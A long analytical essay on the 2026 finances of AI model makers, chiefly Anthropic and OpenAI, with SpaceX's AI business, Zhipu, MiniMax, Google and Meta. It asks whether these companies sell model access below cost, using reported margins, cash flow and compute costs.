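Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, even though the company had an operating loss of $1.3 billion. In the same months of 2025, its operations used $2 billion of cash.

Most of the gap comes from costs that Anthropic paid in shares. Its non-cash adjustments for the nine months total about $5.3 billion. Anthropic also earned $2.4 billion in interest on its cash and investments, which operating cash flow includes but the operating result does not. Subtracting the $1.3 billion operating loss from the sum of these two amounts gives about $6.5 billion, almost all of the reported operating cash flow.

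The remaining items must have roughly cancelled out. For example, customers who pay in advance bring in cash early, while resellers who pay after the sale bring it in late. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 58 percent of the money that customers owed Anthropic at the end of June, according to Lorica.

So the positive cash flow is weaker evidence about prices than it appears. More than a third of it was interest, mostly on money from investors. If Anthropic had received no interest and paid its share-based costs in cash, its operations would have used about $1 billion of cash.

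However, at the end of June Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, $9.4 billion less than the $141.1 billion it had raised over its lifetime. The accounts therefore show that it has not been spending tens of billions of investors' dollars to keep Claude running. Investors have put in far more than $9.4 billion mainly because of what Anthropic has agreed to buy in the future.

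### An upper limit on the cost of serving customers

Anthropic's income statement doesn't seem to include a gross profit. Nolan reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter, which is the entire difference between revenue and the operating result, so there is no separate line for cost of revenue. Anthropic also didn't disclose its cost per token or the number of tokens it processed, as Strauss and O'Reilly complain.

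The accounts still put an upper limit on the cost of inference. In the second quarter of 2026, all compute cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue. Inference is only part of that compute, so on average it cost at most 48 cents per dollar of revenue, even with free users included. In the third quarter, the limit was 58 cents.

Resellers' shares of sales are an additional cost. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle more than 40 percent of Anthropic's sales, but the company doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. The best available figure for all resellers together comes from a person familiar with Anthropic's finances, who told Axios it was 6 to 10 percent of revenue. Adding this figure also accounts for cases where a reseller runs Claude on its own machines and recovers the cost from its share of the sale.

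| Cents per dollar of revenue | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute, including training and free users | 48 | 58 |
| Resellers' share (reported from an unnamed source) | 6–10 | 6–10 |
| **Left after both** | **42–46** | **32–36** |
| All other running costs | 34–38 | 35–39 |
| **Operating result** | **8** | **−3** |

Some of the other running costs, such as support staff and payment fees, also come from serving customers. Anthropic doesn't report them separately, but their size doesn't matter for the second quarter, because customers paid enough to cover every running cost, including research staff and the training of future models. In the third quarter, customer payments fell short of running costs by 3 cents per dollar, but those costs included 12 cents of donations.

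By the first three of the four tests, Anthropic as a whole did not sell below cost in either quarter. In the second of those quarters, its revenue also covered all its costs, which is the fourth test. The same method gives no answer for 2025, because compute cost more than the company's revenue throughout that year and the accounts don't show how much of that compute was used to serve customers.

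An average can hide losses on particular products, but customers who pay by use, mostly for tokens, were profitable to serve as a group. They supplied $26.3 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers supplied $6.9 billion. Total compute cost $18.8 billion. Even if customers who pay by use had consumed all of it, leaving none for subscribers or training, they would have paid $7.5 billion more than it cost. Resellers' shares, at no more than 10 percent of total revenue, would have reduced that surplus to about $4.2 billion.

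The same test can't show whether subscriptions are sold below cost. If subscribers had used half of the compute, they would have consumed $9.4 billion of it while paying $6.9 billion in fees, and the company's totals would be the same. Anthropic could also have lost money on some very large customers. The five largest contributed about 25 percent of revenue over the nine months, and Anthropic may have given some of them steep discounts.

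Suppliers may be charging Anthropic less than the market rate for compute, and so covering part of the serving cost. Anthropic's compute-efficiency ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter, so the market price would have to be more than twice what Anthropic paid before all its compute, including training, would use up its revenue. In the third quarter, the market price would have to be 1.72 times what Anthropic paid. Deducting resellers' shares would lower these thresholds to roughly 1.9 and 1.6.

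The third quarter also provides a partial check, because Anthropic bought about half of its compute at the higher short-term price. If that price was twice the long-term one, paying it for all compute would have raised the bill to about $14.7 billion, or 87 cents per dollar of revenue. Revenue would still have just covered that bill and resellers' shares. A supplier discount could therefore explain part of Anthropic's margin, but it would have to be very large for the average sale to lose money without it.

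### The 85 percent margin

A much higher margin, 85 percent, circulated after the filing. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, in The Information, did not define it. 许's Wallstreetcn article, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, uses the figure more narrowly, for the gross margin on inference as calculated by SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm. SemiAnalysis also put Anthropic's "compute margin" at 41 percent, and 许 warns readers not to substitute one measure for the other.

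The 85 percent figure is therefore best treated as an outside estimate of the margin after inference costs but before training costs. It is unclear whether the estimate includes free users. If it also excludes resellers' shares of revenue, which Anthropic books as a sales expense, the margin after those payments would be between 75 and 79 percent.

Other estimates were lower because they counted more costs. Before the filing, PitchBook used compute data to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44 percent. That estimate appears to include training, since subtracting all compute in the filed accounts leaves 52 percent. Most of the gap between the estimates may come from which costs each one includes, rather than from a large error in either.

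The filed accounts neither confirm nor rule out an 85 percent inference margin. At that margin, inference would have cost about $1.7 billion in the second quarter, leaving $3.8 billion of compute for training and other uses. If the margin held in the third quarter, inference would have cost $2.5 billion and other uses $7.3 billion, almost twice as much as in the second quarter. It would be odd for a company to need so much expensive short-term capacity to meet demand while customers were using only a quarter of its compute. Anthropic may have rented extra machines to avoid taking capacity from research, or its inference margin may have fallen.

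SemiAnalysis had made similar estimates in July, when it put the gross margin of Anthropic's API business above 80 percent and forecast a third-quarter operating profit of $1 billion, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*. Anthropic reported a loss of $567 million, but without the donations it would have made about $1.4 billion. The firm's view of the business was thus reasonably accurate, although that doesn't verify its split between inference and training.

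For the second quarter, the filed accounts and the press estimate of resellers' shares put Anthropic's margin after compute and resellers at 42 to 46 percent or higher. The margin on inference alone could be higher, and SemiAnalysis's figure is a plausible estimate of how much. Only the 42 to 46 percent range is safe to use without knowing how Anthropic divides its compute between training and inference, because it counts all training spending as a cost.

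### Zitron's objection to the profit

Before Anthropic filed, Ed Zitron objected that its accounting for compute made its projected 2026 profit look better, according to Augment Pulse, a newsletter that pieced together the company's finances from public reports. Anthropic had reportedly told investors to expect an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter and warned that later quarters might not be profitable as payments for compute came due.

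A company can make a quarter look more profitable by using compute now and recording the expense later. For example, it might treat the cost of training as an asset and spread it over several years, so that the cash it spends is reported as investment rather than as an immediate expense. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show little room for this. Its capital spending was only $482 million, according to Tully, compared with $8.9 billion of compute expense. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that until recently the company mainly bought computing services from cloud providers and recorded the expense as capacity became available.

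This check would miss a temporary discount from a supplier, because the discount lowers both the payment and the expense. If Anthropic paid unusually little for some of its capacity in the second quarter, the profit overstated what the business could earn at normal prices. Savings of less than $1 billion would have been enough to produce the whole profit. The third-quarter loss supports the view that one profitable quarter proves little.

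The objection is much weaker against the upper limit on serving cost. Compute and resellers' shares would have used up all of the second quarter's revenue only if the accounts left out about $5 billion of compute, almost as much as Anthropic recorded.

Anthropic's future accounts will be harder to check because it is starting to lease equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and will spread the cost of that equipment over time. When accountants treat a lease as a purchase on credit, most of each payment counts as debt repayment and no longer reduces operating cash flow. Both the compute-efficiency ratio and operating cash flow could then improve even if Anthropic pays the same amount for its machines.

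## What is known of OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has never published its accounts. It confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to US regulators on June 8, 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, but does not plan to go public until 2027. For now, outsiders rely on a leak of the audited 2025 statements and on press reports of what OpenAI has told investors since.

The 2025 figures are more reliable. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives the main lines of audited documents he viewed, and people familiar with the matter confirmed audited figures for the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. Zitron is a critic, but he probably hasn't slanted the numbers, because the revenue figure undercuts his own argument. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, by Pixel Envy, points out that he had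 earlier put revenue for the first half of 2025 at $2.27 billion and accused other reporters of inflating OpenAI's sales. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, in *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, had reported $4.3 billion from disclosures to shareholders, which fits the audited total for the year much better.

Caution is still warranted. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on figures she had not seen herself. Zitron's article doesn't explain how OpenAI classifies its costs, and the gross margin depends on that.

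### Costs and losses in 2025

Amounts are in billions of dollars. The last column shows the part of each 2025 cost that OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier and one of its largest shareholders.

| Line | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
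| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| **Operating loss** | **−8.78** | **−20.92** | |
| **Net loss** | **−8.84** | **−60.35** | |

Research and development cost more than OpenAI's revenue in both years. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion of research spending at Microsoft was mostly for training models. Without research spending, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of $1.7 billion in 2025.

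The operating loss grew 2.4 times while revenue grew 3.5 times, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 to $1.60. The eightfold increase in Zitron's headline is in the net loss attributable to the company, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion.

| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −20.92 |
| Fair-value charge on convertible interests and warrants | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items (the remainder) | +2.12 |
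| **Net loss** | **−60.35** |
| Part assigned to other owners | +21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−38.53** |

The fair-value charge is the same kind of non-cash loss that produced most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss. Zitron links it to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company that year. He describes the next step, from $60.35 billion to $38.53 billion, as "removing" costs and says its meaning is unclear. A parent company normally includes all of a subsidiary's loss in its accounts and then assigns part of it to the subsidiary's outside owners, which changes who bears the loss without changing how much the business spent.

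The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* also gives a much smaller figure. It cites the Financial Times' explanation that about $30 billion of the loss was a one-time accounting charge, and that the loss was roughly $8 billion without it. That calculation starts from the $38.53 billion, which excludes losses assigned to other owners. Subtracting the whole fair-value charge from the whole net loss leaves $18.8 billion. The operating loss of $20.92 billion is the right starting point for judging prices.

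Investor documents from the summer of 2025, obtained by the Wall Street Journal and summarized by Fortune (2025), projected $13 billion of revenue, about $22 billion of spending and a $9 billion loss for the year. The revenue forecast was accurate, but audited costs came to $34 billion. Inference accounted for only about $1.8 billion of the difference. The forecast may also have left out pay in shares, which Palazzolo and colleagues list among OpenAI's largest expenses in the first half of the year. OpenAI used only $2.5 billion of cash in those six months.

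### Where OpenAI books its free users

OpenAI's audited gross margin rose from 28 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025, when its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026) instead reports a fall from 40 percent to 33 percent. The two measures seem to differ in which of two large costs they include: inference for free users and the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft.

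According to Muppidi, who took her figures from OpenAI's financial forecasts, the company spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025, of which $4.5 billion was for paying users and $3.9 billion for free users. That is more than the audited cost of revenue, so if both figures are right, OpenAI must have recorded some inference spending outside cost of revenue.

OpenAI's original agreement required it to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to The Information. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* reports payments of $494 million in 2024 and $866 million in the first three quarters of 2025, from documents that Zitron obtained. Those amounts are well below 20 percent of revenue, possibly because they are net of the share that Microsoft owed OpenAI on some of its own sales. The $866 million is still more than the payments to Microsoft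 that OpenAI recorded under marketing and administration combined, and it would make little sense as a research cost, so most of it probably belongs to cost of revenue.

Inference for paying users and $866 million for Microsoft add up to about $5.4 billion, so cost of revenue can include at most $2.1 billion of the $3.9 billion spent on free users. At least $1.8 billion must be recorded elsewhere, most likely in sales and marketing. Companies usually record free use there, according to bfirsh, a Hacker News commenter who runs an inference company. Another commenter had seen companies charge part of it to research, on the grounds that free users produce useful data.

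OpenAI's marketing expense rose fivefold in 2025. If it includes all $3.9 billion, the remaining $1.8 billion is a plausible increase from $1.1 billion in 2024. OpenAI may have changed its method between the two years, as Sevilla and colleagues assumed in their estimate. Muppidi says inference costs quadrupled in 2025, which implies about $2.1 billion in 2024. Adding that year's $494 million for Microsoft gives $2.6 billion, almost exactly the audited cost of revenue. Free use therefore seems to have been counted in cost of revenue in 2024. A later move to marketing would help explain why the audited margin rose while the margin in Muppidi's report fell.

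The payments to Microsoft count against this reading. Only $527 million of marketing expense went to Microsoft, so other suppliers would have had to provide about $3.4 billion of inference for free users. Yet Microsoft received 81 percent of cost of revenue, which covers paying users. That would be a strange way for OpenAI to divide its traffic, though it is possible. Some of the cost of serving free users may still be recorded under cost of revenue or research.

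The leaked figures therefore give a range for the gross margin:

| Free-user inference booked in cost of revenue | Gross margin without free use | Gross margin with all free use |
|---|---|---|
| None of it | 43% | 13% |
| $2.1 billion, the most that fits | 59% | 29% |

The reported 33 percent margin is above the range in the last column, apparently because it leaves out Microsoft's share. It implies costs of about $8.8 billion, which is all inference plus $0.4 billion for everything else. PitchBook also includes free-user inference in the costs behind the 33 percent, although it estimates that inference at only $2.9 billion.

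Microsoft's share should reduce OpenAI's future margins by less than it has so far. According to The Information, OpenAI could have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030, but a new deal in May 2026 will save it $97 billion of that.

### Revenue and losses in 2026

No audited figures exist for 2026. *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* (Zitron) relays first-quarter results from The Information's sources. *OpenAI’s quarterly revenue reportedly hits $10bn as its losses grow* (Dina, 2026) collects several outlets' reports on the next two quarters, including losses and margins from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw.

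| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Adjusted operating loss ($ billion) | Adjusted operating margin | Adjusted costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 5.7 | 6.95 | −122% | $2.22 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 10.1 | −150% | $2.50 |
| Q3 2026 | 10.0 | 10.9 | −109% | $2.09 |

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports a larger third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion. The Journal's $10.9 billion is explicitly an adjusted figure, while Landymore does not describe the $13.5 billion as adjusted. The larger number is therefore probably the full operating loss, and the $2.6 billion difference would be costs that OpenAI excludes from the adjusted figure, most likely stock-based pay. No report states this directly, but a gap of that size is plausible, since Anthropic's adjustments for the same quarter came to $3.0 billion.

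If this is right, OpenAI's full operating margin in the third quarter was about minus 135 percent. The comparable figure for Anthropic was minus 3 percent. The adjusted margins were minus 109 percent for OpenAI and plus 15 percent for Anthropic. Comparing OpenAI's adjusted margin with Anthropic's full margin would make OpenAI look better than it was.

Revenue growth has not yet reduced OpenAI's loss. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion, but adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion. None of the reports divides those costs into inference, training and marketing, so they don't show whether OpenAI lost money on its new customers or trained more models.

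### Cash use in 2026 and 2027

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), which draws on foreign press reports. The 2026 figure is $20 billion higher than the earlier forecast, even though OpenAI raised its revenue forecast by about $5 billion. It used $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the forecast implies an average of almost $14 billion in each of the remaining three quarters.

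These amounts cover more than running ChatGPT. Huxiu mentions spending on training and running models, a chip of OpenAI's own design, and consumer devices.

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from 2026 to 2027, reaching $105 billion. In February it had forecast about $62 billion for 2027, according to The Decoder. If revenue fell $20 billion short of the new forecast and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would use $60 billion in cash instead of $40 billion. The flat run rate in October and November makes such a shortfall plausible.

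A lower figure in 2027 wouldn't mean that OpenAI was close to funding itself. Sacra cites a Financial Times report from September that OpenAI projected $278 billion of negative free cash flow from 2026 through 2030. If that total still holds, 2026 and 2027 account for $85 billion of it, and the next three years would average about $64 billion each. Forlini reports, from a source familiar with the company's finances, that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

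### The compute margin

OpenAI's internal financials contain a more flattering measure. The compute margin is in effect a serving margin, since it subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*, reported the following values from a person with knowledge of the company's finances:

| Date | Compute margin |
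|---|---|
| January 2024 | roughly 35% |
| End of 2024 | about 52% |
| October 2025 | about 70% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the rise in compute margin to cheaper rented computing power, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription tier. The October margin fits the full-year figures, in which inference for paying users cost $4.5 billion, or 34 percent of revenue, leaving a margin of 66 percent.

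The compute margin leaves out the costs of free users, training, customer support and payment fees. Its definition also doesn't mention Microsoft's share of revenue, which at the full rate of 20 percent would have reduced a margin of 70 percent to 50. OpenAI can therefore have a compute margin of 70 percent and a gross margin of 33 percent at almost the same time. The 70 percent is not its profit margin, because it excludes most of the company's costs.

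It is also more than a year old. The October 2025 value is the latest published in the press, and the forecasts in Muppidi's February article suggest that OpenAI expected little change in 2026. It planned to spend $14.1 billion on inference, 66 percent of it for paying users. With revenue then forecast at $30 billion, the compute margin would be 69 percent, or 53 percent if inference for free users is included.

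The margin could have changed since then. Dina cites Bloomberg's report that "aggressive price cuts" helped revenue in the third quarter, and lower prices reduce the margin unless costs fall as fast. OpenAI has also underestimated demand before. In 2025 it spent $8.4 billion on inference after forecasting $6.6 billion, partly because it had to rent extra servers at higher prices.

Advertising could raise OpenAI's compute margin without any improvement in efficiency if the company counts advertising revenue but leaves out the cost of serving the free users who see the ads. The effect is small so far. OpenAI's finance chief put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion in early December, about 6 percent of the company's run rate. Huxiu notes that the figure extrapolates from Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year.

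### OpenAI and the four tests

| What revenue has to cover | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the paying users | Yes, with at least 43% left | Probably, but only forecasts exist |
| Serving all users | Probably, with 13–29% left | Probably, but only forecasts exist |
| Serving all users and training the models on sale | Not settled | Not settled |
| All the company's costs | No, short by $1.60 per dollar of revenue | No, in each of the first three quarters |

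The finding that OpenAI's revenue from paying users in 2025 exceeded the direct cost of serving them is the firmest of the favorable results because it relies only on audited figures. That cost belongs in cost of revenue, which was $7.5 billion. Even if all of it went on paying users, OpenAI had $5.57 billion left from its $13.07 billion in revenue. As with Anthropic, the average could hide losses on some customers or products, and a discount from Microsoft could inflate it. But the average customer would be unprofitable to serve only if the cost without any discount were more than 1.7 times the recorded cost.

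Including the cost of free users requires the leaked inference figures. If those figures are wrong and OpenAI's entire $5.73 billion marketing budget was inference for free users, adding cost of revenue brings the total to $13.23 billion, slightly more than revenue. So OpenAI could have failed this test in 2025 only if free use cost much more than the reported $3.9 billion, or if OpenAI recorded a large amount of that cost in its research budget.

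OpenAI's accounts don't show whether customers covered the cost of training the models they were using, because the $19.18 billion of research spending isn't divided between those models and the ones still in development. After paying to serve all its users in 2025, OpenAI had between $1.7 billion and $3.8 billion left. If the models on sale cost less than that to train, customers covered the cost. The answer also depends on whether the training cost is charged entirely to 2025 or spread over two years.

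In 2026 even the cost of serving customers is uncertain. The upper limit that works for Anthropic isn't available here, because OpenAI's total costs are more than twice its revenue and the reports don't separate out compute. The February forecast gives some reason to expect revenue to cover inference. Inference would have to cost almost 2.5 times the planned $14.1 billion to use up the roughly $35 billion of revenue now expected for the year, compared with an overrun of 27 percent in 2025.

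### How Anthropic differs

Free users account for part of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. In early 2026 only about 5 percent of OpenAI's 910 million weekly users paid, and free use took up 46 percent of its inference spending in 2025. Muppidi reports that Anthropic expected inference costs of $2.7 billion that year, and The Decoder reports an expected compute margin of 53 percent. Together these figures imply that free use made up only about a fifth of Anthropic's inference spending. Anthropic also depends more on business customers. According to Huxiu, more than 1,900 customers each brought it over $1 million in the year to September 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president announced only in November that enterprises now supplied most of its sales. Relative to revenue, the two companies' research spending did not clearly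 differ in 2025. OpenAI spent $1.47 on research for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent about a dollar on compute other than inference, plus its researchers' pay. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's adjusted costs had fallen to 85 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with $2.09 at OpenAI.

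## How these margins compare with those of other companies

Three smaller model makers publish their cost of revenue, which is missing from Anthropic's accounts. One is the AI business inside SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which acquired his lab xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. The others are the Chinese labs Zhipu, now officially called Z.AI, and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January. The figures below come from SpaceX's prospectus, *S-1/A* (2026), and from the half-year reports of Zhipu and MiniMax, both titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Amounts are in millions of dollars.

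| | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Research and development | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI business | Q1 2026 | 818 | 44% | 2,379 | 2,469 |
| Zhipu | First half of 2026 | 142 | 26% | 317 | about 320 |
| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | 117 | 18% | 297 | about 333 |

MiniMax doesn't report an operating loss, so its figure here is gross profit minus research, selling and administrative expenses. Auditors have not checked either Chinese company's half-year results. All three businesses had revenue above their cost of revenue, and each spent between two and three times its revenue on research, compared with about one and a half times for OpenAI in 2025.

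### SpaceX's AI business

The 44 percent margin of SpaceX's AI business covers the social network X, formerly Twitter, as well as a chatbot. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the AI business brought in 6.7 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, excluding X's advertising. That is about $1.25 billion of the AI business's total revenue of $3.2 billion. Its cost of revenue includes cloud computing for subscribers, payment fees, money shared with people who post on X, and amortization, which is the gradual write-off of technology acquired earlier.

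The margin rose from 38 percent a year earlier only because $89 million of quarterly amortization had ended. Without that expense, the earlier margin would have been 50 percent, which is higher than the current one.

SpaceX records most of the growth in its computing costs as research. Quarterly research spending rose by $1.47 billion in a year, and $908 million of the increase was depreciation on GPUs, the chips that train and run models. Cost of revenue rose by only $5 million. That split is reasonable if the new chips were training SpaceX's model, Grok, rather than answering its users. But gross profit for the quarter was $362 million, and if 15 percent of the research spending actually went to answering users, counting it as cost of revenue would eliminate that profit.

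By the second quarter, revenue had tripled to $2.56 billion and the operating loss had halved to $1.26 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that $1.6 billion of the revenue came from new cloud contracts, under which SpaceX rents out computing capacity. One customer supplied 19.5 percent of all SpaceX's revenue, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) takes it to be Anthropic. The improvement came mainly from renting capacity to a rival, so these results are poor evidence about Grok's prices.

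Fortune (2026) also reported the business's first positive adjusted EBITDA, of $1.15 billion. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, so it leaves out what SpaceX paid for its own chips.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu's gross margin fell from 50 to 26 percent in a year, although the margin on its API business rose from just below zero to 24.6 percent. In the first half of 2025 most of its revenue came from models that customers ran on their own infrastructure, and those sales had a margin of 59 percent. The API's share of revenue then grew from 15 to 87 percent. Zhipu pays for the computing behind API sales, and that expense is the main reason its cost of revenue rose.

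That negative margin is a rare example in company filings of a model maker selling below the cost of service. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent slightly more on delivering its API than the 29 million yuan (about $4 million) that customers paid. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows a worse margin for 2023, when the company's cost of revenue exceeded its revenue by 25 percent. Both companies had very low sales at the time, and both margins turned positive as sales grew.

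Zhipu also reports that its average API price has roughly doubled since the start of 2026 and that its inference cost per token has fallen by 80 percent. Those claims are hard to reconcile with a margin of 24.6 percent. The API margin for 2025 was about 19 percent, so Zhipu spent about 81 yuan on delivery for every 100 yuan of revenue. Doubling the price and cutting the cost by 80 percent would reduce that to about 8 yuan. Some of the change may have come after June, since the price figure runs to the end of August, and the lower cost may apply only to some models or chips. If both claims hold across the whole business, the margin for the second half of the year should be far higher.

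MiniMax reported that its gross margin rose to 18 percent, from 12 percent in the first half of 2025, and credited more efficient infrastructure. But subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year accounts gives a margin of 34 percent for the second half of 2025, so the margin has almost halved since then.

The decline seems to have come from the API. MiniMax counts inference and app store commissions as cost of revenue, and puts computing for training under research. In the first nine months of 2025, its API and enterprise business had a gross margin of 69 percent, and its consumer apps 5 percent. The apps had 27.6 million monthly users, but only 1.8 million people paid during those nine months, according to MiniMax's draft prospectus. The API and enterprise share of revenue has since doubled to 63 percent, which should have raised the overall margin. If the apps still earn 5 percent,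 the API and enterprise margin must have dropped to about 25 percent, almost the same as Zhipu's. MiniMax attributes some of its growth to a new "Token Plan", which would help explain the drop if the plan sells tokens at lower prices.

The accounts of both companies also confirm that fair-value charges shrink after a company lists its shares. MiniMax lost $1.87 billion before tax in 2025, on revenue of $79 million. Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* puts MiniMax's research spending that year at $253 million and links the wider loss to a revaluation of its shares. When MiniMax listed, investors' preferred shares became ordinary shares, and its half-year fair-value charge fell from $254 million to $31 million. MiniMax therefore reported an 11 percent smaller total loss, although its operating loss had doubled.

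### Moving a cost into research

A lab can raise its gross margin by recording inference costs as research, just as it can by recording the cost of free use as marketing. Suppose MiniMax recorded $30 million of its inference costs as research because it used the answers to improve its next model. There is no sign that it has done this. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| First half of 2026 | As reported | With 30 moved to research |
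|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 116.6 | 116.6 |
| Cost of revenue | 95.8 | 65.8 |
| Gross profit | 20.8 | 50.8 |
| **Gross margin** | **18%** | **44%** |
| Research and development | 296.9 | 326.9 |
| Selling and administration | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| **Operating loss** | **−333.3** | **−333.3** |

Moving these costs from cost of revenue to research more than doubles the gross margin without any change in prices, computing or cash. Research spending rises by only 10 percent, which few readers would notice, because these companies spend much more on research than on serving customers. At a company with a small research budget, a transfer of this size would stand out. When comparing two labs, it is safer to add research spending and cost of revenue together first, then look at how each company divides the total.

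### Google and Meta

Google and Meta both build frontier models, but neither reports them as a separate business. Alphabet, Google's parent company, divides its accounts into Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of experimental ventures. Google Services includes revenue from subscriptions to its chatbot, Gemini, and Google Cloud includes revenue from developers who buy Gemini tokens through Google's cloud. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 puts most of the cost of developing general AI models under a separate heading, "Alphabet-level activities", together with philanthropy, some legal costs and other shared expenses. These activities cost $10.5 billion that year, but the report doesn't give the share that was spent on models.

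Meta's 2024 annual report divides the company into only two segments, one for its apps and one for headsets and related research. Meta's AI assistant is free, and any advertising revenue it brings in is mixed with what Facebook and Instagram would have earned anyway.

Alphabet made an operating profit of $112.4 billion in 2024. If that figure included a $5 billion loss from selling Gemini below cost, the loss would have reduced profit by about 4 percent, and outsiders couldn't have identified the reason. Google could keep such prices for years without asking investors for money, though its shareholders would bear the cost through lower profits. A rival that depends on outside funding might be unable to match those prices, even if its own service were just as efficient. This example is hypothetical, and Alphabet's accounts don't show whether Google sells Gemini below cost.

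SpaceX reports its AI business separately, so its accounts show how much of the AI losses its other profits can cover. Its satellite internet business, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI business lost $6.4 billion. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* (2026) concludes that Starlink is in effect subsidizing xAI's spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Starlink's profit of $1.7 billion was larger than the AI business's loss.

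But Starlink's profits fall far short of paying for the chips and data centers. The AI business spent $15.8 billion on equipment and buildings in that quarter, according to ICT Business. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March. Because the AI business has a positive gross margin as SpaceX calculates it, Starlink's money appears to pay mainly for research and expansion rather than for cheap access to Grok.

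### Software, cloud computing, drugs and early Amazon

People often compare a lab's gross margin with a software company's. The table below adds three other measures: research as a share of revenue, capital spending as a share of revenue, and how long the company can earn money from what it has built. The figures for the first four companies come from their annual reports, and the 2025 capital spending for SpaceX's AI business, $12.7 billion, comes from the venture investor Tunguz (2026).

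| | Gross margin | Research | Capital spending | How long an asset earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe (software), fiscal 2024 | 89% | 18% | 1% | Photoshop has been on sale since 1990 |
| Microsoft (cloud), fiscal 2025 | 69% | 12% | 23% | Computer equipment: two to six years |
| Merck (drugs), 2024 | 76% | 28% | 5% | Keytruda: 2014 to about 2028 |
| Amazon, 2000 | 24% | 10% | 5% | Warehouses: many years |
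| SpaceX's AI business, 2025 | 32% | 158% | about 400% | A new major Grok version about every eight months |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 26% | 223% | 41% | A new GLM version about every two months |

Microsoft also sells software, but its cloud business alone had about the same gross margin. Amazon's research figure is its spending on "technology and content", which included editing its website. Nearly all of Zhipu's capital spending went on buying one company that owned property and equipment. Zhipu otherwise needs little capital because it rents most of its computing.

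Adobe keeps 89 cents of each dollar after the cost of revenue and spends only 18 cents on research, much of which improves existing products. A lab with the same gross margin could still lose money, because it may have to replace its product within months. In its June 2026 analysis of Anthropic, PitchBook also warns against comparing the lab's use of capital with that of Salesforce or Snowflake, because those software companies needed little outside money at a similar stage.

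A company's profit depends on how long its product sells, as well as on its gross margin. Suppose a company has yearly revenue of 100 and a gross margin of 75 percent, which gives it a gross profit of 75 a year, and its product cost 60 to develop. If the product sells for ten years, development costs 6 a year and leaves 69. If it sells for one year, only 15 is left. If the company has to replace it every six months at the same development cost, it spends 120 a year on development and loses 45. The gross margin is 75 percent in all three cases, but the product has to sell for nearly ten months to earn back its development cost.

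How long a model earns money is harder to say. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but adds that the cost of switching suppliers keeps customers for longer. Zhipu released six versions of its GLM model in about 11 months, but not all of them were separate investments. GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2 and only adds about a month of training. The underlying model can therefore earn money for longer than any single version.

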